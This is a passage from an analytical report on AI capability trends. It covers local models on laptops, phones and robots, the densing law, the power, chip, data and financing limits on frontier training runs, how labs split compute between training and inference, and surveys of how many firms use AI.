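Success on single questions is a poor guide to how well a model will work as an agent, because errors compound over the steps of a task. If each step were as hard as an average query in the study, an agent that got each step right 71.3% of the time and never corrected a mistake would complete a ten-step task about 3% of the time.

The researchers ran a small test on 165 assistant tasks that require tools and 80 tasks in a computer terminal. On the Mac, GPT-OSS-120B completed 28.2% of the terminal tasks. MiniMax-M2.5, the best model they ran there, completed 37.5% of the terminal tasks and 14.2% of the assistant tasks. The same models scored about two percentage points higher on a server with eight H100 chips.

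The results show that a Mac can run a model almost as accurately as a server, though MiniMax-M2.5 ran about 11 times more slowly on the Mac. They do not show that local models match the frontier at agent work, because the test included no closed model. The researchers call the test a sanity check.

### A phone's limits

A phone has much less memory. Saad-Falcon and colleagues ran Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on an iPhone 16 Pro with 8 gigabytes of memory. At 4 bits per parameter, the model takes up 2 gigabytes. The phone can read 60 gigabytes a second from memory, which limits it to 30 tokens a second, compared with about 270 on the Mac.

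| Qwen3-4B at 4 bits | iPhone 16 Pro | Mac with M4 Max |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 38.0% | 44.5% |
| Time per query | 36.8 seconds | 3.5 seconds |
| Power | 9.5 W | 240 W |
| Energy per query | 350 joules | 840 joules |

A 14-watt-hour phone battery holds about 50,000 joules, enough for roughly 140 of these answers if the phone did nothing else. The phone's lower success rate comes mainly from coarser quantization and a shortage of memory.

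Success per watt ignores how long a task takes. By the table's figures, the phone does about 22 times better than the Mac per watt but takes ten times as long, so it does only about twice as well per joule. The phone results need an independent check, because the paper reports a sevenfold advantage per watt, which does not match its own success rates and power figures, and a 16-bit run in which the parameters alone would fill the phone's memory.

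### The densing law

How much a phone will be able to do depends on how quickly developers learn to fit more ability into the same number of parameters. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, estimated that the number of parameters needed for a given performance halves about every 3.3 months. They define a model's capability density as:

Density = effective parameters / actual parameters

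A model's effective parameter count is the number of parameters that a reference model, trained on 1 trillion tokens, would need to get the same benchmark scores. A 4-billion-parameter model that performs like a 12-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 3. To work out the effective count, the researchers trained small reference models in six sizes and fitted a scaling law to their loss on the benchmark answers. They then used larger models to relate loss to scores.

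They applied this to 29 open models and five benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. The highest density reached by any model grew exponentially:

ln(highest density) = A × t + B, with A about 0.007

Here t is the number of days since Meta released its first Llama model in February 2023. The doubling time is ln 2 / 0.007, or 99 days. The first Llama had a density below 0.1. By late 2024, Google's Gemma-2-9B and the Chinese model MiniCPM-3-4B had reached about 3. The researchers have a stake in the result because, according to Tsinghua University's announcement, their team also develops the MiniCPM models.

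Xiao and colleagues attribute much of the rise to more and better training data. The reference model is always trained on 1 trillion tokens, so a model trained on more will have a higher density even without any new technique. The corrected Chinchilla formula predicts the same loss for 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, as in Llama 3, as for 23 billion parameters trained on 1 trillion. The longer training alone gives a density of 2.9, and it takes 15 times the compute of training an 8-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens. This explains only part of a 30-fold rise, but it means that some of the saving in parameters required longer training.

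Benchmark contamination may explain another part. All five benchmarks were public before the first Llama was released, so developers of later models had more opportunity to train on the questions, deliberately or not. The researchers took scores from the developers' own reports where they could, and say they have not solved the problem.

The queries of Saad-Falcon and colleagues allow a rough independent check of the densing law. Llama 3.1 8B, released in July 2024, answered 48.7% of the queries. Qwen3-4B, released nine months later in April 2025, answered about 49% with half the parameters. The law predicts that 1.2 billion parameters would have been enough by then, and Qwen3-4B was allowed to reason at length on the harder questions, which should have helped it. A single pair of models can't refute the law, and an even smaller model might have done as well, but a halving time of 3.3 months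 looks too short for this broader set of queries.

Distillation alone does not explain the trend. Among the distilled or pruned models that Xiao and colleagues examined, only Gemma-2-9B was denser than the model it came from. But Gemma-2-9B, which learned from a model three times its size, is also one of the two densest models they name.

The densing law fails for rare facts. A founding year that could be anything from 1500 to 2025 takes about nine bits to store, however well the developer trains the model. In Li's test of obscure facts, recall rises by about 16 percentage points for every tenfold increase in parameters. A later estimate of the law has density doubling every 3.5 months, which should raise recall at a fixed model size by about 1.3 points a month. Across 100 open models, it rose by 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A phone with a search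 tool can look up such facts, but only while it has a connection.

### Robots that have to act in time

Delays matter more for robots than for chatbots, because a robot that reacts too late may drop what it is holding or hit someone. In *Embodied Foundation Models at the Edge*, Grover, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) survey what stops large models from running on robots, drones and wearable devices. They argue that interference among sensors, memory, heat and timing is often a bigger problem than parameter count.

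OpenVLA is a 7-billion-parameter model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. At 16 bits per parameter it needs about 14 gigabytes, nearly all the memory of Nvidia's Jetson Orin NX, a small computer for robots. The computer has to read all the parameters from memory for each token, and it reads roughly 100 gigabytes a second, so each token takes at least 140 milliseconds. Each movement takes seven tokens (three for position, three for rotation and one for the gripper), so the robot gets about one new movement a second. At 4 bits per parameter it would get about four.

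Cameras and other sensors add to the delay because they use the same memory. If they take up 20 of the 100 gigabytes the memory can move each second, each token takes 175 milliseconds instead of 140. Their traffic comes in bursts, so the delay also varies. A small machine without a fan also slows its chip down when it gets too hot, so a model that met its deadlines at first may begin to miss them during a long job.

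For a controller, the longest delays matter more than the average. A robot that corrects its movements 50 times a second has 20 milliseconds for each correction. If its model usually takes 15 milliseconds but takes 60 milliseconds for one correction in a thousand, the robot misses a deadline about every 20 seconds.

Controllers based on diffusion have a different bottleneck. They refine random noise into a smooth movement over many passes, which takes so much arithmetic that they often make only one or two updates a second. A system called OneDP distills these passes into one. Grover and colleagues report that this raised the rate from about 1.5 updates a second to more than 60.

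| | 1.5 updates per second | 60 updates per second |
|---|---|---|
| Time between updates | 667 ms | 17 ms |
| Distance a gripper moves at 0.5 m per second | 33 cm | 8 mm |
| Distance a car travels at 100 km per hour | 19 m | 46 cm |

Between updates, the robot can carry out a planned movement but can't respond to changes. Vehicles need fast updates even more, as the last row shows, although OneDP controls robots, not cars. Many self-driving vehicles also use lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses and produces scattered points. AI chips are built for dense grids of numbers and handle such data inefficiently, so even a moderately sized lidar model can take memory and computing time away from the controller.

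A robot can still benefit from a large model if a small one makes the quick corrections. In NanoVLA, a large vision-language model interprets the scene and the instruction, while a small visual model controls the movements at a higher rate. Suppose the large model needs one second to revise its plan and the small one makes 60 corrections a second. If someone nudges the cup the robot is reaching for, the small model can adjust the grip within about 17 milliseconds. But the robot may need almost two seconds to respond to a request for a different cup, because the large model has to finish its current plan before starting a new one.

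The large model can also run in a data center. Apple splits work between a model of about 3 billion parameters on the phone and a larger one on its servers. A robot that relies on a remote model must still be able to move safely when the connection fails. Google's Gemini Robotics On-Device avoids this problem by running entirely on the robot. *AI+HW 2035*, a ten-year research agenda (Chen, Cong and colleagues, 2026), lists compact models that run on such devices and rival frontier models as something still to be developed.

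### Affordable capability and the lag of open models

On laptops and phones, these gains are in affordable capability, because people can now do at home what recently required a larger model in a data center. Robots are partly an exception. If a large model's hardware is too slow to meet a robot's deadline, spending more money doesn't help. A faster controller can then make a task possible for the first time, which is a gain in frontier capability even if the controller is a small model.

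How far personal devices trail the frontier depends partly on open-weight models, because people can run these models themselves after downloading their publicly available parameters. Saad-Falcon and colleagues compared the best closed, open and local models in October 2025.

| Test | Best closed model | Best open model of any size | Best local model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning questions | 82.9% | 70.0% | 67.3% |
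| MMLU-Pro | 87.4% | 82.3% | 80.3% |
| SuperGPQA | 66.5% | 63.1% | 50.5% |

On the reasoning questions, most of the gap is between closed and open models, and using a larger open model helps little. Model size matters more on SuperGPQA, where most of the gap is between large and small open models. This fits Li's finding that models need parameters to store knowledge, since SuperGPQA covers 285 specialized subjects. The exact gaps are uncertain because the paper's scores for the same model differ by up to six points between tables.

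From July 2024 to August 2025, the best local model's average score rose by about 1.7 points a month. At that pace, local models would need about five months to gain the eight points that separated the best of them from the best closed model in 2025. The lag was probably longer on difficult questions, because the average includes the chat test, where the gap had almost vanished.

On long tasks, the gap can be much wider. In NetHack games run by Fox and colleagues, the open model Kimi K3 scored less than half as much as GPT-5.6. Kimi K3 is also too large for personal devices. Even at 4 bits per parameter, it needs 11 times the memory of the Mac that ran the best local models.

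## Whether power, chips, memory, data and money will stop larger training runs

The models that perform best on long tasks are too large to run on personal devices, and their developers have mostly built them with ever larger training runs. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The largest known run, for Grok 4, took an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If a shortage of power, chips, memory, data or money stopped this growth, developers would have to find capability gains elsewhere.

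### A forecast from 2024

Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, from August 2024, estimates the largest single training run that each limit would allow by 2030.

| Limit | Largest run by 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Power at one site | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chip production, including memory | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
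| Delays within the cluster | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 10,000 times GPT-4's estimated training compute, would probably be feasible. The largest runs would reach that size if they grew fourfold every year from 2024. Epoch AI expected power to run short first, and then chips.

Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took more compute to train than this path implied. Fourfold growth would have brought the largest run to a little under 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP by then. Developers have since disclosed too little for outsiders to tell whether the largest runs have kept up. But the forecast also depended on assumptions about power, chips and how companies use them, and some of those can now be checked.

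### Power and grid connections

OpenAI is the only leading lab that has disclosed its power capacity over several years. It had 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), outside forecasters expect OpenAI and Anthropic to have 5 to 6 gigawatts each by the end of 2026, and OpenAI expects a "low double-digit" number in 2027.

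Epoch AI forecast in 2024 that a 2030 training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need about 6 gigawatts. Meta had trained Llama 3.1 405B with 16,000 H100 chips, which needed 27 megawatts including cooling and other equipment. The 2030 run would use 5,000 times as much compute. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient, 8-bit arithmetic to double efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long. Together, these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times as much power as Meta's.

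Epoch AI's forecast assumed that all AI data centers in the United States would have 30 gigawatts of power in 2030, and that the largest company would have a third of it. That now looks much too low. If OpenAI has 12 gigawatts by the end of 2027, half of its capacity would provide the 6 gigawatts, although 2027 chips would do less computation with that power than Epoch AI expected from 2030 chips.

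Bringing so much power to one place is harder. The Anthropic-Amazon site in New Carlisle, Indiana, had about 1.1 gigawatts and was among the largest in 2026. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. At that rate, the largest site would reach 5 gigawatts in early 2028. The Grand Coulee dam, the largest power station in the United States, has a capacity of 6.8 gigawatts. In 2024, Epoch AI thought local supply was unlikely to support a training network of more than 10 gigawatts.

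In an earlier projection, reported in PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*, Epoch AI estimated that the leading AI supercomputer of June 2030 would need 9 gigawatts of power, 2 million chips and $200 billion. Starting from New Carlisle, the power record would reach 9 gigawatts by then even if it doubled only every 17 months.

Grid connections are the nearest hard limit on larger training runs. New transmission lines in the United States typically take about ten years, and new power plants recently waited an average of five years for permission to connect. Large transformers can take up to two years to arrive. Companies can avoid some of these delays by generating power on site, because gas and solar plants take less than two years to build. They can also afford to do so, since Epoch AI estimated that even if AI developers paid for all the new power plants, power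 would cost only about 40% as much as the chips by 2030. But gas plants need pipelines, and companies that build gas plants may break their promises to cut carbon emissions.

Another solution is to use many sites at once. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes Anthropic's expansion through five data center projects totaling 1.43 gigawatts. Developers who already had land, permits and grid connections are building them in parallel, so Anthropic does not have to wait for one company to prepare every site.

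Computing capacity per site has grown faster than power because newer chips do more with each watt. Epoch AI found in June 2026 that the record capacity had doubled every seven months since August 2024. The table shows some of the record holders, followed by sites still under construction at the time.

| Date | Site | H100-equivalents (estimated) |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Colossus 1, xAI | 100,000 |
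| June 2025 | New Carlisle, Amazon | 300,000 |
| May 2026 | Prometheus, Meta | 760,000 |
| July 2026 (expected) | Colossus 2, xAI | 1.1 million |
| October 2027 (expected) | Goodnight, Google DeepMind's site in Texas | 2.0 million |
| January 2028 (expected) | Hyperion, Meta | 3.7 million |

Known plans point to slower growth in the largest sites. From Colossus 2 to Hyperion, the record for the largest site is expected to double about every ten months instead of every seven, though companies may still announce larger sites.

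An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16 bits. At 40% utilization, 1.1 million H100-equivalents could perform about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days, nearly eight times Grok 4's estimated training compute. Hyperion could perform about 1.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP in the same time. If training runs used all of Hyperion in early 2028, training compute would have grown about 3.6-fold a year since Grok 4. To keep up the trend of fivefold annual growth, developers would have to train for longer, use lower precision or combine several sites.

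### Chips and their memory

Global chip sales are the clearest measure of how much computing power developers can buy. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023, when companies rushed to buy Nvidia's new H100, it had grown about sixfold. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence is not statistically significant, and any slowdown may reflect a gap between chip generations. Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of its next generation, Rubin, in the quarter that ended in July.

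Google's chips are also adding to supply. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Their combined computing power was 2 million H100-equivalents, twice that of the previous quarter's shipments.

Epoch AI's 2024 forecast of chip supply was about right. Epoch expected the number of chips to grow by 30 to 100% a year and the speed of each chip by 44%. Together, these rates imply that total computing power would grow 1.9- to 2.9-fold a year, and it actually grew 2.5-fold.

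According to the same forecast, a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need almost 20 million H100-equivalents. If one lab could get a fifth of the world's chips, there would have to be about 100 million in total. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025, including about 13 million that year. If yearly sales keep growing 2.5-fold, the total will pass 100 million in the second half of 2027.

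In 2024, the main bottlenecks in chip production were high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and advanced packaging, which joins the processor and its memory in one unit. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most AI chips, planned to expand its packaging capacity by 60% a year through 2026. Wafers, the silicon discs that chips are cut from, were much less scarce. Nvidia's H100s used only about 5% of TSMC's capacity for that generation of chips, so AI companies could get more wafers by outbidding phone makers, at least until AI chips take up most of the supply. After that, growth would depend on new factories, which require a lot of capital and highly specialized workers.

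Some developers face tighter limits than others. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data center in Horinger, China, which uses Huawei's own chips, has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2.

When Epoch AI studied the market for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2024, manufacturers had already sold nearly all their output until 2026. SK Hynix, the leading supplier, expected demand to grow by 60% a year, and one analyst firm forecast that production volume would grow by 45% a year. Actual output has probably grown much faster, because total computing power has grown 2.5-fold a year, which would hardly have been possible unless memory supply had grown at a similar rate. New chips need nearly as much memory per unit of computing power as old ones. Nvidia's GB200, for example, has 2.3 times as much memory as the H100 and 2.5 times its 8-bit speed.

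Much of the growth in high-bandwidth memory (HBM) production in 2024 came from factories that switched from ordinary computer memory, which leaves less memory for phones and PCs. Once manufacturers have converted as much capacity as they are willing to, making more HBM requires new factories. Developers can ease the shortage with quantization and smaller caches, but these save more memory in inference than in training.

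### Training data

The largest known training sets had about 15 trillion tokens in 2024. Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web contained around 500 trillion tokens, excluding duplicates, and would grow by only 50% by 2030. The supply of training data therefore grows far more slowly than that of chips or power.

How soon the text runs out depends on how many tokens a developer uses per parameter. At the Chinchilla ratio of 20, 500 trillion tokens are enough for a model with 25 trillion parameters:

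6 × 25 trillion × 500 trillion = 7.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP

That is 150 times Grok 4's estimated training compute, a level that developers would reach in late 2028 if training compute grew fivefold each year. But Nesov assumes that mixtures of experts need 120 tokens per active parameter. At that ratio, the same text is enough for only about 4 trillion active parameters and 1.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP, and developers would run out of new text in mid-2027.

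Both dates assume that all the compute goes into a single pass over web text. Developers can train on the same text several times, and Epoch AI's most optimistic case allows ten passes. They can also add images and video, which Epoch AI estimated to be equivalent to roughly another 400 trillion tokens, though it is unclear how much a model learns about language or reasoning from them. Reinforcement learning on a model's own attempts uses no web text, so text will last longer if a growing share of training compute goes into it, as it did with Grok 4.

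Synthetic data could remove the data limit, but generating it would take more compute. Suppose a developer wants to train a model with ten times the compute of its best existing one. Epoch AI assumed that step-by-step reasoning lets the existing model write text as good as that of a model with ten times its training compute, but uses ten times as much compute per token. Generating the training data then takes about as much compute as the training itself, so the total doubles. If compute grows fivefold a year, this would delay the larger model by about five months.

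Training on model output, like making repeated attempts at a problem, works best where software can reject wrong answers. Elsewhere, models trained mostly on other models' output may get worse over time. Epoch AI called data the most uncertain of the limits, with a range of more than three orders of magnitude.

### Delays within very large clusters

Adding chips can't speed up a training run indefinitely. The chips process a batch of tokens, combine their results and update the parameters before they start the next batch. Larger batches let more chips work in parallel, but beyond a certain size the extra tokens barely improve each update. Within a batch, the model's layers have to run one after another, forward and then backward. Epoch AI estimated that fixed delays in starting calculations and exchanging results add up to at least 110 microseconds per layer, even within one server.

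A model with 700 trillion parameters, trained on 20 tokens per parameter, needs 14 quadrillion training tokens. With batches of 60 million tokens, the size people believe OpenAI used for GPT-4, training takes about 233 million updates. For training to finish in nine months, each update can take only a tenth of a second. At 120 microseconds per layer, the model could have no more than about 850 layers.

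Chips take longer to exchange results between servers than within one. Allowing for that delay and for larger batches, Epoch AI estimated that a training run could use at most 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² FLOP. The low end is about 6,000 times Grok 4's estimated training compute, and growth of fivefold a year would not reach it until late 2030. Engineers can raise the limit by putting more chips in each server, linking servers more directly or designing models with fewer layers.

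The distance between sites adds little delay to training. For data centers along an 11,000-kilometer loop of optical fiber, Epoch AI calculated a delay of 110 milliseconds per update, which allows 240 million updates in 300 days. Bandwidth is a bigger problem. Each update to a model with 16 trillion parameters would take five seconds through one modern network switch, which would limit a run to about 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP. But companies can install more switches and fiber at a small fraction of the cost of the chips.

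### Money

Spending on AI data centers and chips was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026. The largest cloud companies have increased their capital spending by about 70% a year, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects that this spending will exceed $1 trillion in 2027. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. They would then have to pay for any further growth with savings, borrowing and share sales.

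Anthropic's expansion is a good test of whether lenders will provide the money. It announced a $50 billion plan in November 2025, when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of debt used to finance the expansion, much of it arranged before Anthropic's revenue jumped in 2026.

Most of the money, $34.5 billion, pays for more than a gigawatt of Google's chips. Investors lend it to a separate company, which buys the chips, leases them to Anthropic for five years, and uses the lease payments to repay the debt. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders can recover money from the chips, and Broadcom has agreed to cover up to $29 billion of the remaining losses on most of the loans. Investors accepted 5.75% interest on the largest part of the Broadcom-backed debt and asked for 8.5% on the $4.5 billion without Broadcom's backing. Broadcom's promise explains only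 part of that difference, because the lenders it backs are also repaid first.

Another $15.2 billion in loans pays for the five data center projects. Google backs these loans in a similar way, in case the company that rents the buildings for Anthropic stops paying.

Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. That seems right for the next year or two, but the case is weaker for later years. Broadcom and Google back the loans because they profit from the sale or use of Google's chips, but they can back only so much debt. Lenders have also seen this kind of deal only while Anthropic's revenue was rising, from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion by May 2026.

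The sums are still growing quickly. New Carlisle cost about $35 billion, or $32 billion per gigawatt. At that price, OpenAI's growth from 1.9 to 12 gigawatts would cost about $320 billion, and its cloud suppliers would have to raise most of it. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* finds that growth to 2030 is feasible, but lists a change in investor sentiment among the most credible reasons for a slowdown.

### How long the leading labs can outgrow the industry

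So far, OpenAI and Anthropic have grown faster than the supply of chips because they use a small share of it. Epoch AI's May 2026 analysis estimates how much further they can outgrow it. OpenAI tripled its power capacity in both 2024 and 2025. Because newer chips do more per watt, its compute grew about fourfold a year, from roughly 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. The world's total AI compute about tripled in 2025.

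Epoch AI estimates that 12 to 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were running by then, assuming installation takes three to six months. OpenAI used 10 to 15% of this running capacity, OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20%, and the five labs with the most compute probably used less than half. Much of the rest ran systems that recommend posts and advertisements, models from smaller developers, and AI for images, biology and robotics.

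Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from September, gives an estimate for each lab.

| Lab | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
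| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

The five estimates add up to 6.1 million, which is 38% of 16 million or 51% of 12 million. The ranges for Google and Meta are wide because both also use their chips for other purposes, and Google rents many out.

To show how quickly the room could disappear, Epoch AI supposes that the two leading labs start with 20% of the world's compute and grow fourfold a year while the total grows threefold:

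Share after t years = 20% × (4/3)^t

The share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% within five. If four or five labs grow this fast, the room for growth runs out sooner.

The October figure for chip sales brings the deadline closer. If sales grow 2.5-fold a year, annual growth in the total stock of chips will fall from threefold towards 2.5-fold, and the two labs would reach 80% in a little over three years. Their spending shows no sign of slowing yet. In November, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimated that compute spending was growing about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI.

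Once the leading labs use most of the world's chips, their computing capacity can grow only as fast as total chip production. Epoch AI calculates that continued fourfold annual growth would then require the world's capital spending on AI to more than double every year. In 2025, new capacity grew 2.7-fold while spending by the largest cloud companies grew by about 70%, so each dollar bought about 1.6 times as much as the year before. At that rate, spending would have to grow 2.5-fold a year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would pass $15 trillion in 2030, about 15% of the world's current economic output. Epoch AI thinks such growth is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up the economy.

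Epoch AI nonetheless expects a slowdown rather than a halt. Even if spending stops growing, companies will still add new chips to their old ones every year. Suppose spending had frozen at its 2025 level, when manufacturers sold about 13 million H100-equivalents. If chips had kept improving by 30% a year per dollar and none were retired, the world's stock would still have grown from 20 million to about 89 million in three years. Even if Dettmers is right that hardware has almost stopped improving, the stock would have reached 60 million. Labs can also train new models and test new ideas with the compute they already have.

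A slowdown would still matter a great deal. In the frozen case with better chips, the stock grows about 1.9-fold in the first year and 1.5-fold in the third. If a lab's compute grew at the same pace, a fourfold increase would take about two years and eight months instead of one year.

### How labs divide their compute

A lab short of chips can still enlarge its next training run by taking chips from its other work. How much larger the run can be depends on how the lab uses its chips now. The figures below combine press reports, company filings and Epoch AI's estimates. "Research and development" includes the final training runs that produce released models, as well as experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models.

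| Company and period | Research and development | Inference | Final runs as share of research and development |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | About $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 9.6% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About $9 billion (projected) | About $7 billion | Unknown |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | About $2.7 billion | Unknown |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | Not included | 22.6% |
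| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | Not included | 12.3% |

The last column comes from Denain and Wu's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (2026). They used the stock market filings of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, and estimated the cost of each final run from its training compute. The shares are uncertain. MiniMax's, for example, falls to about 12% without its video models, whose training compute is hard to estimate. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the computation than of the spending shown here, because experiments often leave chips idle between runs.

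OpenAI's inference spending for 2025 is 44% of a reported $16 billion for cloud computing, calculated by subtracting the research budget in Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*. Epoch AI's *Can AI companies become profitable?* uses 40%, and Epoch AI's September estimate is 50%. Epoch AI calculated Anthropic's inference cost from $4.5 billion of revenue and a reported gross margin of 40%.

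OpenAI's spending on research and development grew by about 80% in 2025, while its spending on inference almost quadrupled. Serving customers took a growing share of the company's chips.

These figures contradict an assumption in the 2024 forecast. Epoch AI had reasoned that a lab would use about as much compute to serve a model as to train it. If training compute grows fourfold a year, a lab that serves last year's model while training the next one needs four units of compute for training and one for inference, so training gets 80% of the total. The forecast allowed a single run to use all of that 80%. But inference took 40 to 50% of compute in 2025. If final runs still make up a tenth of research and development compute, they use only about 5% of OpenAI's compute over a year.

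A lab can devote a much larger share of its chips to one run for a few months. But if the run gets 20% of the lab's chips instead of 80%, the forecast's central estimate of the largest run that chips allow falls from 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP to about 2 × 10²⁹, just enough for the run that Epoch AI considered feasible.

The small share of compute that goes to final runs also means that a chip shortage would not stop their growth immediately. A lab that raised this share from 5% to 40% could make its final runs eight times larger without any new chips. That would sustain the historical growth rate of fivefold per year for about 15 months, but the lab would have to give up most of its experiments or most of its customers.

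Customers want more than the labs can supply. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to produce tokens grows three- to fourfold a year while demand grows about tenfold, though it considers the demand figure highly uncertain. The hourly price of renting an AI chip rose about 30% in early 2026. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that chips and software are making computation much cheaper, but usage is growing faster than costs are falling, so total spending keeps rising.

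The shortages that limit training also limit deployment. A lab that can't get enough power for a larger training run can't use that power to run its existing model longer on each problem. Shortages are a reason to favor deployment only if each chip adds more capability by serving a model than by training the next one. The latest chips strengthen the case for deployment, because their capacity to serve agents has grown faster than their arithmetic speed, but a lab still has to choose whether to use each chip for training or deployment.

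Suppose a lab has 100 chips, with 50 serving customers, 45 running experiments and 5 on final training runs. Moving five chips from serving to double the final run would cut the tokens served by 10% and, using the Chinchilla exponent, lower the reducible loss by about 10%. An 11% improvement in serving software would make up for the lost tokens. Doubling the run twice more would take another 30 chips from serving. Customers would then get 70% fewer tokens than at the start, and the reducible loss would be 28% lower. At the current division of compute, a lab can do a somewhat larger run with only a small cut in service, but a much larger one is hard to justify unless the lab gets more chips or gets far more out of those it has.

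## Whether wider use adds to capability

More tokens are worth serving only if customers use them well, and some supporters of deployment think people make poor use of the models they already have. OpenAI calls this a capability overhang, but has defined the term in two ways. *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) defines it as the difference between what AI tools can do and how typical users work with them. *AI for self empowerment* (2026) defines it as the difference between what the tools can do and the value that people, businesses and countries get from them. Someone who starts using a model's longest reasoning for film recommendations narrows the gap under the first definition but not the second.

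OpenAI compared heavy and typical users by counting the reasoning tokens used by subscribers to its $20-a-month Plus plan. A subscriber at the 95th percentile used seven times as many as the median subscriber, and almost three times as many per message. Among active users at OpenAI's business customers, 14% had never tried a reasoning model and 19% had never used data analysis.

These figures show that some people use AI much more than others, but not how much the median user would gain by catching up. Transformer's *The unseen acceleration* (2025) cites a report that OpenAI increasingly finds that better models make little difference to the average ChatGPT user, whose questions are easy. The technology analyst Benedict Evans, quoted by Willison (2026), suspects that people talk of a gap to avoid admitting that the product lacks a clear market. Semafor's *AI’s challenge is not the tech, but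 the user* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, blames the tasks employees give AI, which he thinks are either too small or far too big.

Whether closing the overhang counts as a capability gain depends on which of the three meanings of capability applies. Suppose an accountant learns to hand a month's invoices to an agent instead of asking a chatbot about them one by one. Total work rises, but frontier capability doesn't, because the model could already do the job. Affordable capability rises only in the sense that she can get more done at the same price. Better use raises frontier capability only when someone gets a model to do something it had never done before, as OpenAI did when it changed two settings and nearly tripled a model's score on ARC-AGI-3.

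### How many firms use AI

Every two weeks, the U.S. Census Bureau asks a sample of American firms whether they used AI in the past two weeks. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that 18% of firms used AI in at least one business function between November 2025 and January 2026. Because large firms use AI more, those 18% employed 32% of workers. By July, the share of firms had reached 21.7%, according to an analysis by WeWork in Poets&Quants for Undergrads' *TIME's 2026 Best Colleges Ranking*.

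That was almost exactly the share of firms (22%) that had expected to be using AI within six months. The Federal Reserve (2026) points out that firms also forecast their own adoption well in early 2025. Figures from before November 2025 are not comparable, because until then the Census Bureau asked only about AI used to produce goods or services.

AI use varies by firm size and sector. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), 37% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI in May, compared with less than 20% of those with four or fewer. The rate was about 40% in the information sector and 14% in retail. But a firm counts as a user whether one employee asked a chatbot one question or the whole staff works with agents, so the survey is a poor measure of how much work AI does.

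McKinsey's yearly survey covers depth and results in more detail. For *The state of AI in 2026*, Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,719 people in May and June. Nearly nine in ten said their organization regularly used AI. That share is far above the Census figure, partly because the sample includes many large companies. According to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, 36% of respondents work for organizations with more than $1 billion in revenue.

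| McKinsey's respondents | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Large organizations scaling up agents | 27% | 40% |
| Smaller organizations scaling up agents | 22% | 22% |
| Any positive effect of AI on operating earnings | About 37% | 37% |
| At least 5% of earnings and "significant" value from AI | About 6% | 6% |

In the same survey, 80% of respondents said AI had made them personally more productive. All the results are self-reported, and nobody checked the companies' accounts. Many respondents are senior executives, who have reason to describe their AI projects as successes, so the flat earnings figures are more striking. Nearly three quarters of the companies with the largest gains had redesigned their workflows around AI, compared with a quarter of the rest. The redesigns may have caused the gains, or they may be a sign of better management overall. McKinsey sells advice on such redesigns,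 so it has an interest in the first explanation.

### From more code to finished software

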